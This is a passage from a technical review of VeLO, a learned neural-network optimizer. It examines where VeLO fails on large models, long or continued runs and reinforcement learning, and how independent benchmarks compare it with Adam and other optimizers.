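Meta-training included no speech or translation tasks. The poor ResNet-50 result on held-out images was due to overfitting, which Metz and colleagues tentatively attribute to the limited image distortions in that workload.

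The translation result depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned Adam. In a second comparison, they gave Adam 100 trials and also varied its momentum constants and warm-up, and Adam finished ahead of VeLO. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* independently tested VeLO on MLCommons workloads and did not find it a consistent winner either.

### Larger vision transformers and wider networks

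VeLO's meta-training included vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, so a large ViT differs from the meta-training tasks mainly in size. Metz and colleagues trained ViTs of three sizes, B, L and H, on 900 million images from JFT-3B, a Google image dataset.

VeLO matched or beat Adam on all the ViT-B models, the smallest of the three sizes. According to the paper's main text, it started to fall behind on ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters, and ViT-H, with about 650 million. The caption to the training curves mentions this problem only for ViT-H, so it is unclear whether VeLO's difficulties with ViTs began at 300 million parameters or somewhere above that.

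The Adam baseline was strong because researchers had tuned it by hand for more than a year, including its gradient clipping, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. Falling slightly behind it is a much milder failure than diverging.

In a cleaner test, the developers varied only the width of three kinds of network, from a few units to many thousands. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, well within VeLO's meta-training range, and they retuned Adam's learning rate at each width. On a five-layer transformer language model, VeLO kept roughly the same lead over Adam at every width. A model with 10 million parameters trained by VeLO reached a lower loss than one with 100 million trained by tuned Adam. On an autoencoder and a fully connected image classifier, VeLO's lead shrank as the networks widened, until Adam matched or overtook it.

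The harm from extra width therefore depends on the kind of network. The transformers were up to 16,384 units wide, and five standard layers of that width would have about 16 billion parameters. If the paper reports that range correctly, VeLO kept its lead in short runs on models far larger than those on which it failed elsewhere.

VeLO does adjust somewhat to model size. When its developers trained the five-layer transformer at widths from 32 to 512, VeLO took smaller steps on the wider models, much as a person would lower Adam's learning rate. VeLO doesn't receive the width as an input, so it must be adjusting based on other inputs, such as the variance of the weights, which usually starts out smaller in wide layers. An adjustment learned on narrow networks may not be right for very wide ones, and Thérien and colleagues later built the width into the update.

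### Growing weights in a language model

The first large language model that Metz and colleagues trained with VeLO had 16 layers and 100 million parameters. They trained it on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of C4, a collection of web text, and many of the runs diverged.

The developers traced the divergence to growth in the model's weights. Larger weights produced larger activations (the units' outputs), which eventually became too large for the computer's number format to represent accurately. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so adding 0.5 to 300 gives 300 again. Small differences between activations therefore disappear, and the gradients become unreliable.

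Metz and colleagues think the growth probably happened because the model was much larger than those in the meta-training tasks. The final-loss meta-objective does not directly penalize large weights, and a small model may finish training before they do any harm.

The update formula printed in the VeLO paper could also speed up the growth, because it makes each step proportional to the size of the block's weights. If every step is 1% as long as the block's current weight vector and at right angles to it, the vector grows to about 148 times its original length after 100,000 steps. If the steps instead stayed at 1% of the original length, the vector would grow to only 3.3 times that length. This part of the explanation is uncertain, since Thérien and colleagues write VeLO's update without the factor for weight size.

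The fix was to add a penalty on large weights to the language model's loss, with a coefficient of $10^{-6}$. This form of weight decay acts on the language model's weights, whereas the weight decay in STAR's meta-training acted on the optimizer's own weights. AdamW shrinks the model's weights directly, but this penalty changes the gradients that VeLO receives, so the amount of shrinking depends on how VeLO responds.

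With this penalty, training became stable. VeLO beat Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, at small batch sizes, even though Adafactor had a tuned learning rate, but it fell behind at very large ones. On five-layer transformers with widths of 128 and 512, VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as conventional optimizers could before adding more examples stopped helping. That advantage had disappeared at 100 million parameters. The penalty also gave users another setting to tune besides the run length.

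### An unstable run at 8 billion parameters

The largest test was a single training run of a 32-layer language model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. VeLO was unstable even with the weight decay that had stabilized the smaller model. At the same number of steps, its loss was worse than that of an untuned Adafactor baseline, even though VeLO used batches four times as large and had therefore processed four times as much text.

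The unfamiliar size of the 8-billion-parameter run is one possible explanation, but VeLO was also missing one of its usual inputs. To shorten compilation, the training software reused one piece of code for all the layers, which required the optimizer to treat each layer independently. The copies of VeLO's LSTM therefore couldn't share their usual summary, and the only signal the layers had in common was the overall loss. The 100-million-parameter runs had the same restriction, so it may have contributed to their growing weights too.

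Isolating the layers doesn't always ruin training. On another language model, with 300 million parameters and the same restriction, VeLO did about as well as Adafactor with a tuned learning rate. The paper mentions no such restriction for the ViTs, where VeLO's results still worsened with size. Size is therefore likely part of the cause. But isolation could do more damage in a model with 32 layers than in one with 16, and the developers don't report training the same model with and without the shared summary, a comparison that would separate the two effects.

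Metz and colleagues conclude that VeLO falls behind conventional optimizers above about 500 million parameters. They note that only a few meta-training tasks were at least 5% of that size. VeLO kept up on the 300-million-parameter language model and fell behind on the 650-million-parameter ViT, and the paper describes no model between those sizes, so the threshold is approximate. Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million.

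### Molecular graphs and a simulated robot

Some failures involved moderate-sized or even tiny models. The sixth MLCommons workload was a graph network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and predicts its properties. VeLO finished near the middle of the 20 Adam trials, so a randomly chosen setting from those trials would have had about an even chance of beating it. Metz and colleagues suspect that the task, with its graphs and scientific data, was too different from the meta-training tasks. However, VeLO did well in shorter runs on a graph network for crystals, so graphs alone can't explain the result.

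The developers also tested VeLO on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. They used the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator earns reward by moving to the right. The policy, the network that controlled the robot, had only four layers of 32 units, so its size was not the problem.

With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, VeLO trained a robot that could walk but earned much less reward than one trained by Adam with default settings. When the developers instead estimated the policy's gradient with evolution strategies (ES), the robot learned only to stand still. They also tried giving VeLO different run lengths as input, but it still did worse than Adam.

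Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways in which this kind of training differs from learning on a fixed dataset. The agent's experience changes as its behaviour changes. Its training targets can move too, because many algorithms train a second network to predict future reward and build its targets partly from its own predictions:

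$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, v(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $v(s')$ is the predicted future reward from the next state, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future reward. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a prediction of 5 gives a target of 5.5. If an update raises the prediction to 6, the target becomes 6.4, even though the environment hasn't changed. By contrast, an image of a 2 in a digit dataset keeps the label 2 throughout training.

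Lan and colleagues also point out that a lower loss doesn't reliably mean a better agent. This could be a particular problem for VeLO because the loss is one of its inputs. Moving targets can't explain the worst result, which was on the ES version of Ant, because that task trained only the policy and had no reward-predicting network. VeLO's meta-training also included some noisy gradients, since 8% of the tasks used ES estimates, although those tasks had fixed datasets.

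The decision transformer learned to play games from recordings, so VeLO's updates did not affect the data it trained on next. Moudgil and colleagues later found that VeLO stalled well below AdamW's performance when agents used PPO to learn Atari games by playing them.

Lan and colleagues meta-trained their own optimizer on toy reinforcement-learning tasks, and it could then train agents on unfamiliar tasks in Brax. VeLO's failure on Ant is therefore not a limitation of learned optimizers in general. Their optimizer differed from VeLO in both architecture and meta-training tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

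### Training other learned optimizers

VeLO's developers had included small learned optimizers among its meta-training tasks, hoping it could eventually train its own successors. In these experiments, VeLO replaced Adam in the outer loop of meta-training, so it was training another optimizer.

VeLO mostly did well when the new optimizer had to handle only one task. With meta-gradients from backpropagation, it matched or beat tuned Adam in all five tests, though its progress was erratic. With meta-gradients from ES, it matched or beat tuned Adam in two of three tests and diverged in the third.

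Metz and colleagues then used a mixture of four small image-classification tasks. VeLO matched tuned Adam when it trained the small per-weight optimizer from their earlier work, but diverged when it trained an optimizer with VeLO's own two-level architecture. They suspected noisy meta-gradients and increased the batch size from 32 to 128. This made meta-training much more stable, but VeLO still lagged behind Adam.

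Finally, they repeated VeLO's full meta-training setup on about 4,000 machines, with VeLO as the outer optimizer. The meta-training loss fell at first but diverged after about 500 updates. They then used the same setup to train the hierarchical optimizer design from 2020 instead. This run lasted three days without diverging, and the new optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, though it didn't improve much beyond that.

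This comparison suggests that VeLO's architecture is unusually hard to train. Because its LSTM generates the per-weight networks, a small change in the LSTM can alter many updates. The learned optimizers in VeLO's meta-training were all simpler than this, either plain per-weight networks or just the tunable constants of Adam or SGD. Metz and colleagues conclude that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach".

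### Which kinds of novelty did harm

Metz and colleagues say that all the failures occurred on tasks very unlike those in meta-training. This explanation is hard to test because they had no way to measure, before running a task, how much it differed from the meta-training tasks. VeLO trained NeRFs and speech recognizers well even though they were also unfamiliar. Vision transformers and learned optimizers, by contrast, were task families from meta-training.

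VeLO receives only training statistics, such as gradient averages and the loss, and never the images, words or sounds in the training data. A speech recognizer can therefore seem entirely new to a person and still produce inputs similar to those from VeLO's meta-training.

Many of the failures involved updates whose effects were rare or absent in VeLO's meta-training. In a wider network, the same change to every weight can have a larger combined effect. In Ant, an update to the policy changes the experience the robot learns from next. When VeLO trains a copy of itself, a small update to the LSTM can change how the copy updates every weight in a block.

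VeLO's inputs may also hide some of the differences. Its LSTM receives each gradient statistic $x$ as

$$\text{clip}\left(\log(10^{-8} + |10x|),\, -5,\, 5\right)$$

The LSTM receives the same input, −5, for every statistic smaller than about 0.0007. This limit protects it from extreme inputs and may have helped on many unfamiliar tasks, but the LSTM can also receive identical inputs for two networks whose gradient statistics differ a thousandfold, if both fall below the limit. The per-weight network can't make up for this, because VeLO divides that network's inputs by their typical size within each block, which removes the absolute scale.

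The molecular graph workload doesn't fit this account well. Its dataset was fixed, and the same developers had no trouble with much of the rest of the MLCommons suite. They report the loss for this workload but not the gradients or step sizes, so it isn't clear whether VeLO received unusual inputs or responded badly to ordinary ones.

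## VeLO on longer and continued training runs

VeLO can also fail on a network it otherwise trains well if the run is very long or starts from weights that are already trained. For most of meta-training, runs lasted 200 to 20,000 steps. The developers' automatic checks used runs of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, too short to reveal problems later in training. When Metz and colleagues noticed poor results on longer runs, they added the fourth phase of meta-training, with runs of up to 200,000 steps.

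### Extending the range to 200,000 steps

The developers tested an optimizer meta-trained on runs of at most 20,000 steps for up to 100,000 steps on three small image classifiers and two transformer language models. It did well on some tasks and became unstable on others. They tried two remedies for the instability.

The first was gradient accumulation, which averages the gradients from several batches before making one update. With ten batches per update, 100,000 batches require only 10,000 updates, which is within the range used in the optimizer's meta-training. Training became more stable and reached better results. The optimizer's weights, the networks and the data were unchanged, so the large number of updates was probably the main problem. Averaging also makes the gradients less noisy, which may have helped too.

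The second remedy, more meta-training on runs of 200 to 200,000 steps, removed the instability on one image classifier and greatly improved results on both language models.

Phase four of VeLO's meta-training used the same range. This slowed meta-training considerably, because the average run grew from about 4,300 steps to about 29,000, assuming the lengths followed the log-uniform distribution in the paper. Metz and colleagues report a dramatic improvement on long runs, though some of it may be due to the phase's shift toward larger tasks.

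Sources disagree about the final limit. The VeLO paper's main text and its description of phase four both give 200,000 steps, the figure Moudgil and colleagues also use. One line in the paper's appendix gives 20,000 for both early and late meta-training, but this is evidently a misprint. PyLO's *Key Concepts and Glossary*, part of the documentation for a library of learned optimizers, gives 150,000, which is the threshold of a safeguard that VeLO's developers released later.

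### Worse results from more training

Even after phase four, VeLO's performance relative to conventional optimizers declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, and it declined further beyond that length. *Train Small, Generalize Large* (2024) lists longer runs and much wider models as VeLO's two known weaknesses.

The clearest example is the graph network for crystals, which predicts the energy of an inorganic material from its atoms and the distances between them. After 46,000 steps, VeLO's training loss was lower than Adam's after 184,000. Adam's learning rate was tuned but constant, so VeLO's ability to make smaller updates near the end may explain part of the gap. VeLO remained far ahead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it did worse relative to Adam, and its own results were also worse than in shorter runs.

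The range of run lengths in meta-training is a better explanation for this decline than truncation bias, which can't be the cause because VeLO's meta-gradients came from complete runs. Runs longer than 200,000 steps never contributed to the score, and runs close to that length were rare. Under a log-uniform distribution, about a third of phase-four runs would exceed 20,000 steps, but only 4% would exceed 150,000.

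The longest runs may have had even less influence than that. Thousands of machines computed meta-gradients in parallel, and the central program discarded any based on a version of $\theta$ more than about ten updates old. Long runs on slow tasks took the most time, so their results were the most likely to arrive too late. Metz and colleagues say they are unsure how much these delays affected meta-training. Their automatic checks in phase four also stopped at 100,000 steps.

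VeLO had also not been meta-trained on graph networks, which could have made it more fragile. But this was equally true at 150,000 steps, when VeLO was still ahead, so the length of the run must have contributed. One possible mechanism is the weight growth that destabilized the 100-million-parameter language model. In the earlier calculation, doubling the run to 200,000 steps would raise the growth factor from 148 to about 22,000. The paper doesn't report weight sizes for the crystal network, so this explanation is only a guess.

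Kristiansen and colleagues found a much sharper decline on shorter runs. They meta-trained VeLO's architecture to adapt an already trained image classifier, ResNet-34, to 25 new categories, using runs of 10 to 500 steps. They also tested the released VeLO and their own optimizer, L3RS, which mixes Adam and SGD steps separately for each layer. Each run received its correct length as an input. The table shows the average accuracy on held-out images:

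| Optimizer | Meta-training run lengths | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO's architecture, newly meta-trained | 10–500 | 86.6% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Released VeLO | 200–200,000 | 78.1% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| L3RS | 10–500 | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.4% |

Random guessing among 25 categories gives 4% accuracy, so at 2,500 steps the newly meta-trained optimizer had left the classifier no better than chance. The released VeLO has the same architecture and kept improving, which suggests that the short meta-training runs caused the collapse. But L3RS was meta-trained on equally short runs and didn't collapse. Kristiansen and colleagues suspect that VeLO's complexity and many parameters make it more sensitive to unfamiliar run lengths, while L3RS can fall back on its two conventional optimizers.

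### The learned schedule

VeLO's time inputs depend only on the fraction of the run completed, $t/T$, so they are the same halfway through a run of 2,000 steps as halfway through a run of 400,000. In a very long run, these inputs stay within their usual range, but VeLO makes far more updates at each stage than it did in meta-training. L3RS also receives the total run length as an input.

VeLO uses the fraction of training completed and its other inputs to produce something like a learning-rate schedule, although nobody programmed one. Metz and colleagues measured its average step size while it trained an image classifier and a small transformer. The steps grew quickly, shrank quickly, grew slowly for much of the run, and then shrank again near the end. The initial warm-up and final decay resemble schedules that people write by hand, but the developers had not previously seen the slow growth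 in between. Step sizes also differed by as much as a factor of a million between blocks of weights in the same network. None of the hand-designed optimizers that Metz and colleagues examined produced such a spread.

The final decay helps explain why VeLO's loss drops so late. As in the noisy quadratic, the noise from larger steps fades once the steps shrink. VeLO was meta-trained only on the final loss, so on some easy tasks, where many optimizers get close to zero loss, it looks slow until the very end.

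A VeLO run stopped before step $T$ misses the late drop in loss. Many hand-written schedules have the same drawback, but Adam with a constant learning rate does not. Metz and colleagues tried to meta-train optimizers that gave users more options, including training without a target length, but had trouble getting this to work.

### Continuing past the planned end

Suppose someone trains a network with VeLO for 8,000 steps and then decides to continue to 20,000. If $T$ stays at 8,000, the fraction completed rises from 1 to 2.5. The last three of VeLO's nine time inputs, the soft switches centred on 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, then take these values:

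| Step | Fraction completed | Switch at 0.9 | Switch at 1.0 | Switch at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8,000 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 8,800 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10,400 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fraction never exceeded 1 in meta-training, so the switch at 1.0 never rose above 0 and the switch at 1.1 never rose above −0.76. Both exceed those limits soon after step 8,000. From about step 10,400, all nine switches stay close to 1, so they no longer show how far training has progressed.

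Metz and colleagues tested this 8,000-step example on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, comparing four ways of continuing the run. The methods differ in the step count they give VeLO and in whether they keep its internal state, which includes running averages of gradients and losses.

| Method | Internal state | Step count and $T$ at the restart | Fraction completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continuation | Kept | 8,000 of 8,000 | 1 to 2.5 |
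| Full reset | Cleared | 0 of 12,000 | 0 to 1 |
| Reset steps | Kept | 0 of 12,000 | 0 to 1 |
| Increase steps | Kept | 8,000 of 20,000 | 0.4 to 1 |

The developers then compared the four methods on 620 tasks. Each task had 20,000 steps, divided between two VeLO runs at a random point, usually between 5,000 and 15,000. Naive continuation had the highest final loss in 52% of the experiments, and it tended to diverge slowly in the examples the developers looked at. Full reset was the second worst, often causing a large spike in the loss followed by a slow and incomplete recovery. Increase steps was the best method in 49% of experiments, and reset steps was the best in 25%.

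Naive continuation and reset steps start from the same weights and internal state. They differ only in the step count and $T$, so the out-of-range fraction is the likely cause of naive continuation's poor results. Full reset uses the same step count and $T$ as reset steps but clears the internal state. It does worse than reset steps, which suggests that VeLO needs a gradient history that fits the weights it is updating. In meta-training, the history was empty only when the weights were random.

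The developers also trained each task in a single 20,000-step run. This was the best option in 38% of experiments, and it beat the "increase steps" method in 54%. An interrupted run can therefore often match an uninterrupted one if the user raises $T$ and keeps the internal state. These percentages only rank the methods, so a method that lost by a tiny margin counts the same as one that diverged.

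### Taking over a trained network

VeLO has a similar problem when another optimizer did the earlier training, because it has no internal state from that training. Metz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for 12,000. The loss spiked immediately. VeLO eventually did better than Adam would have if it had continued, but it ended with a higher loss than it reached in 12,000 steps from random weights.

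The problem matters most for fine-tuning, adapting an existing network to a new task. Kristiansen and colleagues' experiments on the 25 new categories show how much the starting weights matter. The table gives accuracy on held-out images for the released VeLO and for the best of six versions of Adam, which used three learning rates, each with and without decay.

| Starting weights | Layers trained | VeLO, 500 steps | Adam, 500 steps | VeLO, 2,500 steps | Adam, 2,500 steps |
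|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All | 53.7% | 46.6% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Already trained | All | 78.1% | 86.7% | 83.4% | 88.9% |
| Already trained | Final layer only | 80.7% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

VeLO beat Adam from random weights and lost to it from trained ones, although the architecture and the kind of task were the same. In the last row, the researchers froze the trained layers and updated only the final layer, which had not yet learned the new categories. At 500 steps, VeLO did better this way than when it updated the whole network. A plausible reason is that its early updates damage useful features in the trained layers, and it needs time to repair them. (VeLO's small lead over Adam in that row is less informative, because Adam did best with the highest learning rate in the search and might have done better with a higher one.)

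Trained weights aren't inherently harder for a learned optimizer. Kristiansen and colleagues meta-trained a version of VeLO for fine-tuning, always starting from a trained network. It reached 86.6% from trained weights in 500 steps, about the same as the best Adam, but only 7.9% from random weights. Each version of VeLO matched or beat Adam from the kind of starting weights used in its own meta-training, and did worse than Adam from the other kind.

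### The accumulation safeguard

Metz and colleagues released a version of VeLO with "guard rails" for long runs. If the user asks for more than 150,000 steps, the software accumulates gradients automatically to keep the number of VeLO's updates below that threshold. For example, it can turn a run of 500,000 batches into 125,000 updates by averaging the gradients from four batches at a time:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{4}\left(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4\right)$$

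The network's weights stay fixed while the software computes the four gradients. VeLO receives only their average, and its time inputs run from 0 to 1 over the 125,000 updates. The threshold is well below the nominal limit of 200,000 and matches the run length at which VeLO still did well on the crystal network. A 200,000-step run on that network would become 100,000 updates, each using twice as much data.

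The safeguard avoids long runs but doesn't make VeLO any better at them. Whether it makes training less efficient depends on how noisy the gradients are. Averaging four independent gradients cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, which can make each update more useful. With very little noise, the four gradients are nearly identical, so three of them are wasted. Accumulation still saves some computation, because VeLO's own calculations run only once for every four batches.

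Accumulation does nothing about the spike when VeLO takes over a trained network. It also requires the user to know the run's length in advance, so extending a finished run still means choosing a new $T$. Metz and colleagues expect other ways of meta-training to help with longer runs, but they list the problem as unsolved.

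## Independent tests of VeLO, 2023 to 2026

Most results on VeLO so far come from the people who built it. In 2023, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Samsung checked those results and questioned most of the main claims about VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*

### Four workloads and five rivals

The Edinburgh group trained four workloads from the MLCommons suite. VeLO's developers had already tried two of them, the ResNet-50 image classifier and the graph network for molecules, which uses the OGBG dataset. The other two were a recommendation model that predicts ad clicks in the Criteo dataset and a U-Net that reconstructs medical scans from the FastMRI dataset.

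The researchers compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam (Adam with a look-ahead form of momentum), NAdamW, and SGD with either heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum. They chose one setting for each baseline in advance and did no tuning.

They compared the optimizers' losses after a fixed number of steps, and also how quickly each one reached a target. To set a target, they took every optimizer's median result after 75% of the budget and used the best of these. They then divided each optimizer's time by the fastest time:

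$$r = \frac{\text{time this optimizer needs}}{\text{time the fastest optimizer needs}}$$

On the molecular workload, Adam reached the training target in 9,277 seconds and VeLO in 13,215, so VeLO's ratio was 1.42. The final score combines the ratios from all four workloads. An optimizer that is always the fastest scores 1, and one that never reaches a target scores 0.

### A mixed ranking

After equal numbers of steps, the losses were:

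| Workload | Training: VeLO | Training: Adam | Training: best rival | Held-out: VeLO | Held-out: Adam | Held-out: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1225 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 | 0.1237 |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2702 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 0.0470 | 1.502 | 1.944 | 1.635 |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0515 | 0.0462 |

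VeLO had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers on the molecular workload and ranked third or fourth on the others. On held-out data, it was clearly the best on ImageNet. It had the highest held-out loss on the molecular workload, but its average precision, the benchmark's own measure for that task, was 27.6, almost the same as the best score of 27.7 for NAdamW. The two SGD methods had the lowest held-out losses on that workload, but their average precision was only about 23.

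VeLO beat NAdamW on ImageNet, classifying 72.9% of held-out images correctly to NAdamW's 71.5%. However, a conventional run with settings from a hyperparameter search reached 77.4%.

Adam reached the training targets fastest on all four workloads, scoring 1.00 for both seconds and steps. VeLO scored 0.19 for seconds and 0.00 for steps. The zero is misleading, because VeLO reached two of the four targets, each in about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam. The score covers only a limited range of ratios, and VeLO's probably fell just outside it. On the held-out targets, VeLO had the best score for seconds (0.71, with NAdamW next at 0.49), but for steps it scored 0.39 against Adam's 0.50.

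The Edinburgh group attributes the good held-out scores to overfitting. On several of these workloads, reducing the training loss past some point makes held-out results worse, so an optimizer that reduces it less effectively can score better on held-out data. VeLO also completes fewer steps in a given time, which has the same effect as stopping early. Slower steps can't fully explain the ImageNet result, though, since VeLO also had the lowest held-out loss there after equal numbers of steps.

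### The declared number of steps

VeLO's one remaining setting is the run length that the user declares at the start. The researchers estimated how many steps VeLO could complete in the time allowed, then declared either all of them or 75% of them. The table gives the seconds VeLO needed to reach each target:

| Target | Steps declared | Criteo | FastMRI | ImageNet | OGBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
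| Training | 100% | missed | missed | missed | 13,215 |
| Training | 75% | 6,088 | missed | missed | missed |
| Held-out | 100% | missed | 5,728 | 62,587 | 8,779 |
| Held-out | 75% | missed | 5,913 | 58,713 | 7,238 |

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* concludes that the declared length is a critical hyperparameter that needs tuning for each problem. The molecular result supports this well. VeLO's average precision on the training data was 76.6 with the full length, just above the target of 75.9, but 72.6 with the shorter one. Repeated runs varied by only about 1.

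The Criteo result is much weaker evidence. Both versions finished with an average loss above the target of 0.12215, and the version counted as missing the target finished slightly lower (0.1232 against 0.1236). The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so the 75% version probably dipped below the target briefly.

Declaring fewer steps also worsened training performance and improved held-out performance. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%, while held-out accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.2%. Someone who plans to use a whole budget and wants the lowest training loss can declare the whole budget, but someone who wants to reach a certain quality as soon as possible has to guess how many steps to declare.

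When the training budget is set in hours, declaring it to VeLO requires estimating how many steps will fit. The researchers estimated from short timing runs that VeLO could complete 79,460 steps on the molecular workload, but the first full run completed only 74,972.

The Adam-type optimizers had a similar setting, the planned number of steps over which their learning rates rose briefly and then decayed. The researchers set it to 75% of the benchmark's suggested run length. Adam's learning rate was therefore finishing its decay at about the point in the budget where they set the targets, while VeLO with the full length had not yet reached its late drop in loss, which put it at a disadvantage in a comparison of speed. The 75% version is a fairer match for Adam, but it still scored only 0.16 on training targets in seconds and 0.03 in steps.

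### Why the two sets of results disagree

The Edinburgh group suggests that VeLO's developers compared it with too few optimizers, since they used only Adam in their MLCommons tests. But Adam had a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four workloads here, so the number of optimizers can't explain much of why the results differ. Adam's settings probably matter more.

The clearest example is ResNet-50, on which the two groups obtained nearly opposite results. In the developers' tests, VeLO and Adam reached about the same training loss, but Adam did much better on held-out images. In the Edinburgh tests, Adam's training loss was less than half of VeLO's, but Adam did worse on held-out images. The developers drew Adam's settings from ranges meant to give good held-out performance, and such settings can raise training loss. The conventional ImageNet run with searched settings had a training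 loss of 0.55, more than ten times that of the Edinburgh group's Adam, but classified far more held-out images correctly. VeLO may have behaved similarly in both studies but been compared with differently tuned versions of Adam.

Adam's settings also matter on VeLOdrome, where its learning rate stayed constant in the main speed-up figures.

Task similarity is harder to assess. The researchers attribute part of VeLO's poor performance to how much MLCommons differs from the optimizer's meta-training tasks, but in the appendix they say they chose these four workloads to be as close to those tasks as possible. They note that meta-training included many residual networks and autoencoders, and that the graph and recommendation models consist largely of fully connected layers, though the gradients might still differ. They left out the vision transformer, the translation model and the DeepSpeech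 recognizer, the three workloads on which VeLO's developers had reported a lower training loss than Adam's.

VeLO did worse on some workloads when training was measured in seconds instead of steps. A VeLO step took about 39% longer than a NAdamW step on Criteo and 18% longer than a heavy-ball step on ImageNet, but only 1% longer than a Nesterov step on the molecular workload. Slow updates were only part of the problem, since Adam also beat VeLO when training was measured in steps.

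The critique rests on only four workloads, none of them a language model, with three runs each. The researchers also didn't repeat the VeLOdrome comparison, for which the developers had not released their code, so VeLO may still be much faster than Adam on those small tasks. The Edinburgh results are evidence that such speed-ups don't carry over to larger workloads. That weakens the economic case for VeLO, because its meta-training is worthwhile only if people can use it on new problems.

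### VeLO in PyTorch

VeLO did better in a later test. In *PyLO* (2026), Janson, Thérien and colleagues presented a PyTorch version of VeLO and compared it with a tuned Adam with a decaying learning rate. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, and a GPT-2-style language model on 10 billion tokens of web text for about 19,000 steps.

| Model | Weights | Measure | VeLO | Adam |
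|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | Held-out accuracy | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-2 style | 355 million | Final loss | 2.89 | 2.91 |

The gap in the language model's loss is small, and without repeated runs it could be due to chance. Still, VeLO, without tuning, performed at least as well as a tuned competing optimizer on two standard workloads. Both workloads were within the limits on model size and run length that VeLO's developers described.

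Janson and colleagues also tried giving VeLO a hand-written learning-rate schedule, but this brought little improvement, perhaps because VeLO already produces its own.

Speed was a bigger obstacle. For every weight, VeLO computes about 30 input numbers, and ordinary PyTorch code writes them all to the graphics chip's main memory and reads them back. The researchers wrote code that computes these numbers twice, first to find their typical size and then to feed them to the per-weight network, and never stores the full set. On this hardware, repeating the arithmetic is cheaper than moving the data. They measured these times on one A100 chip with small batches (32 images or 4 text sequences):

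| Part of a training step | ViT-B/16 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the gradient | 55.7 ms | 589.7 ms |
| Adam's update | 4.9 ms | 20.1 ms |
| VeLO's update, ordinary code | 585.1 ms | 2,378.9 ms |
| VeLO's update, new code | 113.6 ms | 284.4 ms |

Even with the new code, a whole VeLO step takes 2.8 times as long as an Adam step on the ViT and 1.4 times as long on the language model. Larger batches shrink this overhead because the update takes the same time regardless of batch size. If a single chip processed the language model's real batch of 512 sequences four at a time, computing the gradient would take about 75 seconds, and VeLO's update would add less than 0.4%. The overhead would not shrink if 128 chips shared the batch and each repeated the full update. Splitting the update among the chips avoids most of that repetition. When four newer chips did this with a 125-million-parameter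 model, VeLO's steps took 13% longer than Adam's.

### Reinforcement learning

VeLO's developers found that it trained the simulated Ant robot poorly. Lan and colleagues also show VeLO far behind Adam on Ant, but they estimated VeLO's curve from a figure in the VeLO paper, so their result is not an independent test.

In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran VeLO themselves. They used PPO, the same algorithm as in one of the developers' tests, on Ant and on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They tuned Adam separately for each game. Across the four games together, only OPEN, their own learned optimizer, which they had meta-trained on those games, scored higher than Adam, so VeLO scored below Adam.

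Run length can't explain the MinAtar result, because a run with the published settings makes about 39,000 updates, well within the range used in VeLO's meta-training. An Ant run makes about 312,000, more than any run in that meta-training, so run length could be a second cause of poor performance on Ant.

The developers' explanation was that reinforcement learning is too unlike VeLO's meta-training tasks. Goldie and colleagues doubt that adding such tasks would be enough. They identify three difficulties that ordinary learned optimizers have no means of addressing:

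- The data changes as the agent changes.
- Some of the network's units go dormant, which makes it harder for the agent to learn new things.
- The agent has to keep exploring, or it may settle for a mediocre strategy.

OPEN receives extra inputs to address the first two difficulties, including how dormant each unit is and how far training has progressed on the current batch of experience. To address the third, it can add random noise to the policy's weights. OPEN is meta-trained to maximize the agent's reward at the end of training, whereas VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final loss. When the researchers repeated the meta-training on a shortened game without the dormancy input, the agents' rewards dropped sharply.

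They also meta-trained a plainer optimizer that received only gradients and their running averages. OPEN clearly beat it on three of the four games, although both had been meta-trained on the same game. This supports the view that meta-training on familiar tasks is not enough. On Ant, however, the plainer optimizer did about as well as OPEN and Adam. Lan and colleagues similarly found that STAR, the stabilized optimizer from 2022, matched Adam on Ant after being meta-trained there. So the lack of such tasks in VeLO's meta-training might fully explain its failure on Ant, but probably not its results on the games.

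STAR was not a dependable optimizer for agents in general. It failed on a simple grid game, and its performance collapsed late in training on a simulated humanoid. When Lan and colleagues meta-trained it on Ant, more than half of the settings they tried ended in numerical errors.

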